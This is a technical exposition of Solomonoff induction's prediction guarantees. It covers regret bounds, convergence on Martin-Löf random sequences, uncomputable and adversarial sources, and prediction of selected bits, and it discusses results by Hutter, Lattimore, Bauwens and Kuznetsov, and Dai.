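The logarithmic score has no lower bound, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality doesn't apply directly. A direct argument works better. By dominance, M is never more than k bits behind the informed agent on any string, so we only need to bound how far ahead M can get.

M is b bits ahead after a string x when M(x) is 2ᵇ times μ(x). The ratio M(x)/μ(x), which Gács's proof also uses, is a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value never exceeds its current value. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 or less ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Setting c = 2ᵇ shows that the probability that M is ever b bits ahead is at most 2⁻ᵇ.

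In this case, the proof starts with the set of all strings at which M's lead first reaches b bits. No string in the set is a prefix of another, so M's probabilities for them add up to at most 1. The source's probability for each string is at most 2⁻ᵇ times M's, so the source's probabilities add up to at most 2⁻ᵇ. This sum is the probability that M's lead ever reaches b bits.

On a lucky run, the mixture of a fair coin, "always heads" and the 3/4 coin can get ahead of the fair coin. The mixture gives HHHH a probability of 0.360 and the fair coin gives it 0.0625, so the mixture is ahead by log₂(0.360/0.0625), or 2.5 bits. When the fair coin generates the data, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the mixture ever gets this far ahead to about 17%, and HHHH alone has a 6% chance of occurring.

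With k = b = 10, M is never more than 10 bits behind, and the chance that it ever gets 10 bits ahead is at most 1/1,024. So with probability at least 99.9%, the two total scores always stay within 10 bits of each other. After a million rounds, that is a difference of at most 0.00001 bits per round.

The mixture can stay ahead of the informed agent permanently. In the equal mixture of the fair coin and the fading coin, suppose that the flips come from the fair coin and the fading coin's weight happens to settle at 60%. The fair coin's weight has then fallen from 50% to 40%, so the mixture has given the data 1.25 times the probability that the fair coin gave it. The mixture's lead over the informed agent therefore settles at 0.32 bits. M can get ahead of the informed agent only through a lucky lead like this, and the lead's effect on the payoff rate shrinks to zero as the run continues.

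### Martin-Löf randomness

"With probability 1" allows exceptions with total probability zero. For the fair coin, one exception is an endless sequence of heads, which is clearly not random. Along it, M's probability of another head approaches 1 instead of 1/2. It would be a neat result if all the exceptions were clearly non-random, because M's probabilities would then converge on every sequence that looks like the source's output.

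Per Martin-Löf precisely defined what it means for a sequence to look random in 1966. His definition uses tests, each consisting of sets of sequences U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. The source must give Uₙ a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and a single program must be able to list, for each n, finite strings whose continuations make up Uₙ. A sequence fails the test if it lies in every one of the sets. For a fair coin, Uₙ could contain all sequences that begin with n heads, so that only the all-heads sequence fails. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for the source if it fails no such test. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, describes such a sequence as typical of the source, since it obeys the law of large numbers and every other regularity that a program can check.

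Levin found an equivalent definition that uses M. A sequence is random for μ exactly when there is some fixed number that M(x)/μ(x) never exceeds for any beginning x of the sequence. The base-2 logarithm of the smallest such number is the sequence's randomness deficiency. By Ville's inequality, the deficiency exceeds b bits with probability at most 2⁻ᵇ, so a sequence drawn from μ is random with probability 1.

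Under the logarithmic score, the payoff rates of M and the best computable agent converge on every random sequence, because Levin's definition of randomness limits how far M can get ahead and dominance limits how far it can fall behind. Other payoff rules depend on M's probability for each next bit, and it was much harder to find out whether the rates converge on every random sequence under those rules.

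#### A proof with a gap

Convergence on all random sequences was a textbook result for some time. In *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, Hutter (2003) asked whether it was true. In his paper on loss bounds from the same year, he called it an interesting open question and described Vitányi and Li's published proof as incomplete. He added that earlier results by Vladimir Vovk were not strong enough to settle it.

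For a computable predictor that dominates the source, the result does hold. A program can add up the Hellinger distances between such a predictor and the source along a sequence, and list the strings on which the total passes a given limit. The expected total is finite, so the sets of sequences whose totals pass higher and higher limits form a Martin-Löf test. A sequence with an infinite total fails this test, so it isn't random.

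The argument fails for M because M is not computable. A program can approximate M(x) from below, but M's prediction is a ratio of two such values, so the estimate can move up or down as the program runs. The program therefore can't verify that a total has passed the limit. The set of exceptions still has probability zero, but *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* points out that there may be no test of the required kind that covers it.

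### Universal predictors that fail on a random sequence

Hutter and Muchnik gave the first negative answer in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*. They construct a sequence α one bit at a time. Bit n is 0 if the string so far followed by a 0 has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ under M, and 1 otherwise.

This rule keeps M's probability for the first n bits of α at or below 2⁻ⁿ, their probability under the fair coin. If bit n is 0, this bound follows directly from the rule. If bit n is 1, M assigns at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ to the earlier bits and more than 2⁻ⁿ of that to the continuation with 0, which leaves less than 2⁻ⁿ for the continuation with 1. So α is random for the fair coin by Levin's definition.

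Next they build a predictor that goes wrong on α. It gives weight 1/9 to any universal mixture and 8/9 to the hypothesis from the discussion of Chaitin's number, which spreads its probability evenly over the sequences that come before α in numerical order. A weight of 1/9 is enough to make the combination universal. But whenever α has a 0 followed by a 1, the combination gives that 0 a probability of at least 2/3, when the true value is 1/2. In the long run, every random sequence of coin flips contains the pattern 01 at a quarter of its positions, so the error occurs in a quarter of all rounds.

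These errors give extra probability to the bit that occurs, so in each of these rounds the predictor gains at least log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, on the informed agent. These gains alone would average about 0.1 bits per round over all rounds, but the predictor's total lead has an upper limit because α is random, so it must lose as much in the other rounds. Its logarithmic payoff rate is therefore the same as the informed agent's, even though its probabilities never converge.

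#### Every mixture has such a sequence

Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture* that, for every universal mixture, there is a sequence that is random for the fair coin on which the mixture's probabilities do not converge to 1/2. The problem therefore extends beyond one specially built predictor, and choosing a better universal machine cannot fix it for mixtures. They remark that a mixture without this fault would have given a reason to prefer one choice of mixture to another.

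Their easier theorem uses the probability that the raw M loses at each string. One hypothesis in the mixture copies M, except that it gives probability zero to any string with a 1 where the rule for α would have put a 0. It agrees with M along α, so its weight in the mixture never falls. At every 0 of α, it leaves unassigned the probability that M gives to a 1. M's own probabilities for 0 and 1 therefore add up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount there, so they can't both approach 1/2.

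This failure might be due only to normalisation, but their harder theorem shows that M's probability for the bit that actually comes next does not converge to 1/2 along α. If it did, long beginnings of α could be described in noticeably fewer bits than they contain, and no program can compress a random sequence by that much.

One of their lemmas shows how little a failure to converge may reduce an agent's payoff. The hypothesis from Hutter and Muchnik's construction assigns probability below 1/2 to a 1 whenever the next bit of α is a 1, and probability 1 to a 0 whenever the next bit is a 0. An agent that followed only this hypothesis would guess 0 in every round and be right half of the time, because half of the bits of α are 0s. The informed agent can't expect to do better on a fair coin.

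Saarinen extends Hutter and Muchnik's result, and the easier of Lattimore and Hutter's two theorems, from the fair coin to every computable source whose probabilities for the next bit stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, such as the coin with a 0.7 probability of heads. Saarinen sees the failures as further weakening Solomonoff induction's standing as a gold standard of learning. That judgment seems too strong for a claim about payoffs, because the claim doesn't cover sequences of probability zero. Sterkenburg thinks it is too much to demand success on every individual sequence in any case, and notes that any two universal predictors of this type disagree forever on some sequence.

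Randomness isn't necessary for convergence either. Hutter and Muchnik prove that for every universal predictor there is a computable source and a sequence, not random for that source, on which the ratio of predicted to true probability tends to 1. So the sequences on which M succeeds are not exactly the random ones, and nobody has a simple description of them.

#### What the exceptions change in practice

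A fair coin produces α with probability zero. So does every other computable source, because no program can compute α, whereas a program can compute any single infinite sequence that a computable source produces with positive probability. Lattimore and Hutter also cite Kenshi Miyabe's result that every universal predictor converges on all 2-random sequences. These sequences pass even the randomness tests that a program could run if it could look up whether any other program halts. The set of these sequences also has probability 1 for a fair coin.

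A predictor can converge on every random sequence if it gives up some universality. Hutter and Muchnik construct such a predictor, W, by discarding leaky hypotheses. If, for some n, a hypothesis's probabilities for all strings of n bits add up to 1 − 1/n or less, W sets that hypothesis's probabilities to zero on strings of n or more bits. Proper probability distributions never meet this condition, so W keeps them all, dominates every computable source, and satisfies the same kind of payoff bounds as M.

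However, W gives most sources less weight than M does. The i-th hypothesis on W's list has weight i⁻⁶ × 2⁻ⁱ, so the limit on the total relative entropy is about 735 nats for the thousandth hypothesis. With M, the limit is at most about 14 nats plus a constant that doesn't depend on the source. Switching to W would therefore remove a failure that has probability zero, but for most sources it would make the guarantee for a finite number of rounds much weaker.

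## Sources that are not computable but do not react

The regret bounds assume that a program can calculate the source's probabilities. Their proofs use this assumption only once, to show that the relative entropy D between the source and M never exceeds k ln 2. The bound of √(2nD) on the regret holds for any source. Dividing it by the number of rounds, n, gives √(2D/n), so the payoff rates converge whenever D grows more slowly than n, even if the source isn't computable.

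### Checking a source with a computable predictor

To check a source μ, look for a computable predictor ρ that does well on it. M dominates ρ, so M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ ρ(x), where k is now the complexity of ρ. It follows that

ln [μ(x)/M(x)] ≤ ln [μ(x)/ρ(x)] + k ln 2.

Averaging over the source's n-bit strings shows that M's relative entropy exceeds ρ's by at most k ln 2. So if ρ's relative entropy per round tends to zero, M's does too. A computable source meets this condition with itself as ρ. Hutter treats the case where ρ's total relative entropy stays below a constant, and his bounds then hold with that constant added to k ln 2. The rates converge even if the total keeps growing, provided it grows more slowly than n.

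D is bounded for some uncomputable sources. Suppose someone picks either a fair coin or a 0.7 coin at the start and flips it forever, and the probability of picking the fair one is an uncomputable number. No program can calculate this source's probabilities. But M gives every string at least its true probability times the smaller of the two coins' weights, as Hutter points out for any finite mixture. If the coins have complexities 10 and 20, D is at most 13.9 nats.

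A source that changes at uncomputable times can also pass the test. Suppose it starts with a 0.7 coin and switches between that and a 0.3 coin s times in n rounds. Let ρ assign probability 1/(t + 1) to a switch after round t. Then ρ gives the true list of switches a probability of at least 1/nˢ⁺¹, so its relative entropy is at most (s + 1) ln n. For ten switches in a million rounds, this is 152 nats. If ρ has complexity 20, D is at most 166 nats and the regret is at most 0.018 guesses per round. The source passes the test if s ln n becomes small compared with n as n grows.

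On other sources of this kind, M's agent doesn't match the informed agent's payoff rate. Suppose someone flips a fair coin forever, writes down the results, and uses the record as the source. The source is a single fixed sequence, and with probability 1 no program can compute it. The informed agent knows the record and guesses every bit correctly, while M's agent is right half the time. D grows by about ln 2 nats per round, and the gap between their payoff rates stays at 1/2.

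M can also do well without a computable ρ, because its mixture includes hypotheses that a program can only approximate from below. Let bit n of a sequence be 1 if program number n eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. No program can calculate this sequence, but a program can print the first n bits if it is given n and the number of the first n programs that halt. It runs all n programs in parallel until that many have halted, then prints 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Each of the two numbers takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so M gives the first million bits a probability of at least 2⁻⁸⁰, apart from a constant factor. Every wrong guess at least halves M's probability for the string, so M's agent makes at most 80 wrong guesses, plus a constant, in the first million rounds.

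### A coin with an uncomputable bias

Nearly every number between 0 and 1 is uncomputable, because there are only countably many programs. Suppose that a coin's probability of heads is such a number, θ. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a computable predictor that works for every θ. After n flips with h heads, it gives the next head a probability of

(h + 1)/(n + 2).

The discussion of absolute errors used this same predictor for a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. On HTTH it gives the four outcomes probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, so the whole string has probability 1/30.

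In general, the rule treats all n + 1 possible numbers of heads as equally likely, and all strings with the same number of heads as equally likely. If C strings of length n have h heads, each of them gets probability 1/[(n + 1)C]. For HTTH, C is 6, which again gives 1/30. A coin of bias θ also gives these C strings equal probabilities, which add up to at most 1, so each is at most 1/C. The coin's probability for any string is therefore at most n + 1 times the probability Laplace's rule gives it, and the relative entropy is at most ln(n + 1).

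For a million flips, this is 13.8 nats. If Laplace's rule has a complexity of 20 bits, that adds 13.9 nats, so D is at most 27.7 nats. The bound √(2nD) is then 7,440 lost guesses, or 0.0074 per round. After a hundred million flips, it is 80,400, or 0.0008 per round. Under the logarithmic score, M is at most 39.9 bits behind the informed agent on every string of a million flips.

The limit of ln(n + 1) holds even for the worst θ. For a typical θ, Hutter gives a relative entropy of about ½ ln n plus a constant. He explains that n flips determine the bias only to within about 1/√n, and that writing down a number to that accuracy takes about ½ log₂ n bits. For a bias close to 0.7 and a million flips, his formula gives 6.3 nats.

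Unlike the limit for a computable source, ½ ln n has no upper bound. Jorma Rissanen proved in the 1980s that for almost every bias, no predictor's relative entropy can grow noticeably more slowly than ½ ln n. M's expected regret under the logarithmic score therefore grows without bound for almost every coin, although the regret per round tends to zero.

#### Whether each prediction converges

The payoff rate can converge even if large errors occasionally occur. If D is 27.7 nats, the expected squared errors over a million flips sum to at most 13.8, so the expected number of errors above 0.1 is at most about 1,380. This limit grows with ln n, so it doesn't rule out large errors that recur forever.

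Scott Garrabrant asked in *Two questions about Solomonoff Induction* whether M's probability of heads converges with probability 1 to a coin's uncomputable bias. One commenter argued that M would come to favour programs that calculate an approximate bias, and that the approximation would improve as more flips justified a longer program. The commenter couldn't prove this, because a hypothesis might gain by fitting accidental patterns in the flips. Another commenter suggested Laplace's rule, also without a proof, and guessed that its total logarithmic score would stay within a finite distance of the true coin's. That guess is wrong on average, because the distance grows like ½ ln n.

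We can still use Laplace's rule to prove that, for almost every bias, M's predictions approach the bias with probability 1. Suppose someone picks the bias at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then flips the coin forever. The flips then follow the probabilities of Laplace's rule, which is a computable source. By the convergence theorem, M's predictions approach those of Laplace's rule with probability 1, and by the law of large numbers, the predictions of Laplace's rule approach the bias. If the biases for which M might fail to converge had a positive total length, the experiment would have a positive chance of failure, which would contradict this result, so their total length is zero. However, the argument doesn't prove convergence for any particular bias, and an unusual number such as Chaitin's might be an exception.

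### Rules that cover only some of the bits

Suppose an infinite sequence is made of pairs in which the second bit repeats the first, as in 00 11 11 00, and the first bits follow no computable pattern. An agent that knew the first bits in advance would beat any program, so the useful comparison covers only the second bits, which a simple program always predicts correctly.

Classification is a practical case. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, describe a learner that takes images of written characters and predicts which character each one shows. The labels may follow a fairly simple rule even if no simple distribution produces the images.

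The usual proof doesn't work here, because M can gain on the free bits and lose on the ruled ones. The hypothesis that the free bits are fair coin flips and the ruled bits repeat them gives every string of n matching pairs probability 2⁻ⁿ, so by dominance M's total logarithmic loss is at most n + k bits. If M's loss on the free bits is n, its loss on the repeated bits is at most k. But if the free bits have some structure and M loses only n/2 on them, the inequality permits a loss of n/2 + k on the repeated bits, even though they are easy to predict.

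Lattimore and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen in the long run. Their theorem covers any computable rule that, given the past bits, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. For every sequence that always obeys the rule, with no probability-zero set of exceptions, the probability that normalised M assigns to the bits the rule predicts tends to 1, provided the rule makes infinitely many predictions.

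The proof bounds the weight of programs that obey the rule for a while and then break it. Since the rule is computable, another program can detect the first break and halt there. The weight M gives to the string so far followed by the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times the weight of programs that print exactly that longer string and halt. Changing the last bit of a string changes the length of its shortest description by at most a constant, so a similar bound holds with the correct bit in place of the wrong one. Along any infinite sequence, programs that print the string so far and halt make up a share of M's weight on that string that tends to zero, so the probability of the wrong bit also tends to zero.

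The last step relies on an unpublished theorem by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, which gives no rate. Bruno Bauwens and German Kuznetsov returned to the problem in October 2026 in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. They could not find a public version of the theorem's proof. Their own argument avoids the theorem and bounds the total error.

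#### Why normalisation matters

The theorem is false for the raw M, because M can lose nearly all of its remaining probability at some strings. Lattimore and colleagues construct such strings with a short procedure that takes a number j, starts with the empty string, and approximates M from below. Whenever it finds that adding one of the two possible next bits gives a string with probability above 2⁻ʲ, it adds the other bit. Each step gives up more than 2⁻ʲ of probability, so the procedure must end, at a string z whose two one-bit continuations have probability at most 2⁻ʲ each. M(z) is much larger, because a program can output z by following the procedure, and it only needs to include j, which takes about 2 log₂ j bits. For j = 30, the two continuations have a total probability of at most about two billionths, while M(z) is at least a constant times 1/900.

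Joining such strings together gives an infinite sequence on which the raw M repeatedly almost stops predicting. Writing each bit twice gives a sequence that obeys the repetition rule, but the raw M's probability for the repeated bit falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often.

Normalising M removes the problem. An agent makes the same guesses and bets with either version of M, so it does worse with the unnormalised version only when it is scored on the probabilities it states.

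### How large the errors on the ruled bits can be

Let k be the length of a program that checks whether a string obeys the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that, on every sequence that obeys the rule, the normalised M's squared errors on the ruled bits sum to at most a constant times k⁴ × 4ᵏ.

The proof starts with the probability w(x) that M gives to following the rule up to x and breaking it at the next bit. These probabilities add up to at most 1 over all strings, because a sequence can break the rule for the first time only once. The goal is to construct a hypothesis B that obeys the rule and nearly always gives x much more probability than w(x). A program can only approximate w from below, so the construction is a game in which Alice raises the values of w and Bob responds by raising those of B.

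For each i, Bob looks for strings along a single sequence at which w exceeds 2⁻ⁱB. When he finds i(i + 1)2ⁱ of them, he raises B along the sequence until 2⁻ⁱB reaches w at one of them. Raising B by δ reduces the excess by 2⁻ⁱδ at each string, or by i(i + 1)δ in total. The total excess can't be more than 1, so Bob adds at most 1/[i(i + 1)] to B for each i, and at most 1 overall.

Along any sequence, fewer than i(i + 1)2ⁱ strings then have a ratio w/B between 2⁻ⁱ and twice that. The squares of these ratios add up to at most 4i(i + 1)/2ⁱ, which sums to 32 over all i. (A small change to B handles ratios above 1.) Without squaring, the bound for each i would be 2i(i + 1), which has an infinite sum. Since B's program is hardly longer than the rule's, dominance bounds M's errors by about 2ᵏ times these ratios, so the squared errors have a factor of about 4ᵏ.

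A wrong guess on a ruled bit requires an error of at least 1/2, which adds at least 1/4 to the sum of squares. M's agent therefore makes only finitely many wrong guesses on the ruled bits, at most four times the upper bound on that sum. Because the errors tend to zero, its payoff rate on those bits approaches that of an agent that knows the rule, for any bounded payoff rule.

The limit on wrong guesses is enormous even for short rules, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether it can be polynomial in k. They have a polynomial bound for classifiers, where a program computes each label from its input within a fixed computable time limit, and the inputs can be any strings in any order. The squared errors on the labels add up to at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴. The proof adapts the halving algorithm, which predicts what most of the rules that have been right so far predict. Each mistake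 eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so with 2ᵏ rules there are at most k mistakes. The time limit makes it possible to list the rules without waiting for programs that never finish.

The next table leaves out constants, which the paper doesn't specify, and uses base-2 logarithms.

| What follows a rule | Form of the bound on the squared errors | k = 10 | k = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
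| The whole sequence | k ln 2 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| Labels, with a time limit | k³(log k)⁴ | 122,000 | 2.8 million |
| Any ruled bits | k⁴ × 4ᵏ | 10 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The absolute errors on ruled bits have no such limit. Even when the rule is just that every second bit is 0, for infinitely many N some N-bit string obeys the rule but M's errors on the ruled bits add up to at least a constant times log N/(log log N)². A seller who knows M's probabilities could therefore take any number of points from M's agent by selling it tickets on bits that are always 0. The losses grow slowly, because for any given rule the errors over N rounds add up to at most a constant times (log N)²(log log N)².

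Much of the difficulty arises because M also predicts the free bits. Hutter suggests conditioning on the inputs instead, so that every hypothesis gives probabilities only for the labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the absolute errors of the best predictor of this kind sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. This guarantee for the labels is almost the same as M's guarantee for a fully computable sequence.

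#### Ruled bits that are random

Garrabrant also asked whether M's probability for fair coin flips converges to 1/2 when every second bit is a flip and an adversary chooses the others. The adversary can see all past bits and use an uncomputable method. Lattimore and colleagues leave the same question open for any computable random pattern, and expect it to need a different approach.

Kusum answers it for a different predictor, which has access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs that can consult it. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. With the oracle, the mixture includes a hypothesis that follows the rule on the ruled bits and copies the mixture's predictions everywhere else. The hypothesis and the mixture make the same predictions on the free bits, so gains there can't offset losses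 on the ruled bits. The expected squared errors on the ruled bits add up to at most (k + C)(ln 2)/2, where C is a constant. The ordinary mixture M can't include a hypothesis that copies it in this way, because M's predictions are uncomputable, and Kusum notes that the question remains open for M.

### Whether nature's sources are computable

Hutter considers the assumption of a computable source very weak, because he takes every valid physical theory to be computable to any precision. But these theories contain constants, such as particle masses, and there is no obvious reason for those constants to be computable.

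Hutter's formula for the uncomputable bias extends to sources with d unknown constants, if the probabilities depend smoothly enough on those constants. The growing part of the relative entropy is then about (d/2) ln n, which is slow enough for the payoff rates to still converge. Twenty uncomputable constants, for example, add about 138 nats over a million rounds. That alone would allow a regret of 0.017 guesses per round. The guarantee fails if the source keeps producing new structure that the informed agent knows and M can't learn, like the recorded coin flips.

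Sterkenburg objects that computability is still an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Sterkenburg therefore separates two standards for a universal predictor. It is reliable if its predictions converge to the true probabilities on every computable source. It is optimal if it does as well as any computable predictor, whatever the sequence. Optimality requires only the competing predictors to be computable, not the source, and it seems reasonable to assume that any prediction method a person could write down is computable. The LessWrong post *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable* makes the same argument.

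M isn't reliable on the recorded coin flips, because the true probability of every bit is 0 or 1 and M's stays near 1/2. The exact claim, which compares M's agent with the informed agent, is therefore false for this source. The forum claim, which compares M's agent with the best computable agent, is still true, because with probability 1 no computable agent guesses more than half of the bits correctly in the long run either.

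The bound on M's logarithmic regret holds on every sequence, so M is optimal under the logarithmic score. Sterkenburg's proof of optimality covers only this score. For guesses and bets, the same guarantee fails on sequences built to contradict the predictor.

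## Sources that react to the predictor

M's agent guesses deterministically, so anyone who knew M's probabilities could work out each guess and make the next bit the opposite. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, described such a sequence to show that a trivial program can beat Solomonoff induction at guessing. The exact claim still holds, because no computable source produces the sequence. But if a source reacts to an agent's choices in ways that affect the agent's later payoffs, the claim can fail even when everything is computable.

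### The contradicting sequence

Suppose a correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong guess loses 1 point. M's agent guesses the bit to which M assigns the higher probability, the sequence continues with the other bit, and after n rounds the agent has −n points. Two other agents, one that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1, have totals that add up to zero, because exactly one of them is right in each round. After every round at least one of them therefore has zero points or more, so at least one of them has zero points or more infinitely often.

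M's guesses depend only on the earlier bits, so someone could write the whole sequence down before the game, even though it seems to react to the agent. But no program can compute the sequence, because M's agent makes at most k wrong guesses on any sequence that a k-bit program computes, and here it is wrong in every round. Dai therefore imagines an opponent with a hypercomputer.

A simple mixture, unlike M, has a computable contradicting sequence. The earlier mixture of a fair coin, "always heads" and the 3/4 coin first gives heads a probability of 0.6875, so the contradicting sequence starts with tails. The next probabilities of heads are 0.55, 0.528 and 0.515, so tails follows each time. The mixture never predicts tails, because none of its hypotheses favours tails, so the contradicting sequence is all tails. M includes hypotheses that favour tails and would soon predict this sequence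 correctly, so only a more complicated sequence can keep contradicting M.

The small mixture's predictions approach 1/2, and so do M's on the sequence that contradicts it. Let 1/2 − e be the probability that M gives to the bit that comes next. In that round, M's log loss exceeds that of a predictor that always states 1/2 by −log₂(1 − 2e) bits. This excess is never negative, and by dominance it totals at most k bits, where k is the complexity of the fair coin. Each round's excess is at least 2e/ln 2, so the errors e add up to at most 0.347k. For k = 10, the errors add up to at most 3.47 over the whole infinite sequence, and at most 31 rounds have an error above 0.1.

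By Levin's definition, the sequence is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin, because M assigns its first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. In the long run, half of its bits are therefore 0s, and no computable agent can guess more than half of them correctly. "Always 0" and "always 1" both have a payoff rate of 0, the best a computable agent can achieve, while M's agent has a rate of −1.

### Three games on the same sequence

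How much M's agent loses depends on whether the payoff rule lets it risk less when its probabilities are close to 1/2. The logarithmic score allows this, as does a game in which the player starts with some money and can bet any part of it on the next bit at even odds. A forced guess always risks a whole point, so the agent loses that point even when the error in its probabilities is tiny.

Suppose the player in the money game stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of its money on the more likely bit, where p is M's probability for that bit. Its money is multiplied by 2p if it wins and by 2(1 − p) if it loses. After a string x of n bits, it has 2ⁿM(x) times its starting money. The logarithm of this factor is M's logarithmic score plus n, so the money game and the logarithmic score measure the same thing. M's player therefore always has at least 2⁻ᵏ times the money of a computable player of complexity k.

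This equivalence holds only if the player chooses its stakes in that way. A player that instead maximises its expected money will bet everything whenever p is above 1/2, and the contradicting sequence bankrupts it the first time it does so.

The table shows the results after a million rounds on the contradicting sequence, with k = 10 for the fair coin and a starting sum of $1,000.

| Game | M's player | A simple computable player |
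| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic score | at least −1,000,010 bits | −1,000,000 bits, by always stating 1/2 |
| Money at even odds | at least $0.98 | $1,000, by never betting |
| Guess for ±1 point | −1,000,000 points | at least 0 points, by always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 |

### Whether such sequences are exceptional

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, correctly argued in Dai's thread that M's probabilities would approach 50% on such a sequence and that its logarithmic loss would stay finite. He also expected good probabilities to lead to good decisions in "non-devilish environments", and suspected that the example assumed an adversary strictly more intelligent than the predictor.

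His reply is right for computable sources, because each gives the contradicting sequence probability zero. But the example is about uncomputable sources. Claiming that devilish sequences are rare among those requires a prior over uncomputable worlds, which nobody in the exchange supplied.

Dai argues that no such prior can be fully general. The argument resembles Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be defined in fewer than twenty words" seems to define that number in fewer than twenty words. Given any well-defined probability distribution P and an extremely small number with a short name, we can describe the first object, in some fixed order, to which P gives a probability below that number. This description is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should have given the object a much higher probability.

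A second version of the argument uses dominance. For each n, there is a first object whose probability under P is below a threshold that shrinks enormously fast as n grows. Another distribution can give that object probability 3⁻ⁿ, so P fails to dominate that distribution. Abram Demski, another participant, wondered whether such objects are well defined, since a language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. Dai answered that they are well defined for any particular P that is itself well defined.

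One sentence describes the contradicting sequence, yet M gives its first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. This example doesn't show that such sequences are common. Yudkowsky's reply is a judgment about the actual world that may well be true, but no theorem supports it.

### Choosing at random among strategies

A commenter in a later forum discussion proposed avoiding the problem with a different agent, which chooses at random among all computable strategies and gives more weight to those that would have earned more so far. Each strategy starts with a weight w of about 2⁻ᵏ, where k here is the strategy's complexity. In every round, the agent picks a strategy with probability proportional to its weight and follows it. It then multiplies every strategy's weight by e^(ηg), where g is the payoff between 0 and 1 that the strategy would have earned in that round and η is a small positive number.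 Bayes' rule is the special case in which g is the logarithmic score in nats and η is 1.

The proof of the regret bound resembles the one from dominance. Let G be the total payoff of some strategy over n rounds and A the agent's expected total payoff. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, and to at least we^(ηG) at the end, because that one strategy contributes this much. Hoeffding's lemma, an inequality for bounded random quantities, shows that in a round where the agent's expected payoff is a, the sum of the weights grows by a factor of at most exp(ηa + η²/8). Multiplying over all rounds gives

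we^(ηG) ≤ exp(ηA + η²n/8),

and taking logarithms gives

G − A ≤ ln(1/w)/η + ηn/8.

The best choice of η makes the right-hand side √(n ln(1/w)/2), or about 0.59√(nk). This choice depends on n and k, but an agent that doesn't know them in advance can shrink η over the rounds instead, and its regret still grows at most like √n.

The bound holds for every sequence of bits, including those from a source with access to all the weights, as long as the source fixes each bit without access to the agent's random choice for that round. For example, such a source could always print the bit that the agent is less likely to guess. Over a million rounds, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least 500,000 times. If both have complexity 10, the agent's expected number of correct guesses is at least 498,100. M's agent guesses every bit wrong on the sequence made of the opposites of its guesses.

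The commenter claimed that the regret would be at most a constant, which is wrong for forced guesses. If the n bits are fair coin flips, any agent averages n/2 correct guesses. The better of "always 0" and "always 1" in hindsight averages about n/2 + 0.4√n, because the numbers of 0s and 1s typically differ by an amount of order √n. The agent's average regret is therefore about 0.4√n, so some sequence of flips causes at least that much. This is about 400 guesses for a million rounds and grows without limit, so no agent can stay within a constant of both strategies on every sequence.

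Randomising can't raise an agent's expected payoff on a computable source, so the word "stochastic" in the original claim hasn't mattered until now. It matters on the contradicting sequence because a program that guesses by flipping a coin is right half the time on average. The best computable stochastic agent therefore easily beats M's agent.

M's agent could also randomise by sampling its guesses from M's probabilities. On the contradicting sequence, its expected number of correct guesses would then be at most 3.47 below the coin-flipping program's. But it would no longer have the guarantee for computable sources, as the 0.7 coin showed. The weighted agent approaches the best computable payoff rate on both the contradicting sequence and computable sources. It is no easier to build than M, because no program can list exactly the strategies that always produce a guess.

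### Probabilities that a person can name but not compute

Dai also looked for examples without an adversary. These examples use the busy beaver function BB(n), the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n states can print before halting. No program can calculate this function for every n, because it grows faster than any computable function.

In one example, a person believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and guessing 0 correctly pays BB(101). The person can tell that this bet has a high expected payoff without calculating either number. M's k-bit cap under the logarithmic score assumes that a program can calculate the competitor's probabilities, and a person who names probabilities symbolically doesn't meet that assumption. Any single value such as BB(100) is computable, since a program could contain it, but a program containing BB(2¹⁰⁰) would be astronomically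 long even though the name is short.

Dai's other example has a computable competitor but an uncomputable source. The sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 earns 1 point if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 always earns 2⁻¹⁰⁰ points. Dai argues that no computable strategy does better than "always bet on 1".

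M's agent bets on 0 whenever M gives 0 a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. After a block of ones ends, this happens at positions that are easy to describe from the blocks so far, such as twice the length of the last one. In later blocks, these bets fail because the next zero comes at a position that takes more than 100 bits to describe. The failed bets recur in every later block, so M's agent falls behind by a total that grows without limit.

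The payoff rates still converge in this game because M's logarithmic loss per round tends to zero. If the first n bits contain s zeros, a predictor that allows for rare zeros has a total loss of at most (s + 1) ln n nats, by the same calculation as for a source that switches between two coins, and s grows extremely slowly.

Dai anticipated that the zeros might be too rare and proposed another sequence. Each block's length is the smallest number that no program of 100 bits or fewer can produce from the earlier lengths. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ such programs, so no block is longer than 2¹⁰¹, and M's loss per round no longer tends to zero. The sequence's description contains no adversary, but the effect is similar, because each zero falls at roughly the first position where M assigns it too low a probability to bet on it.

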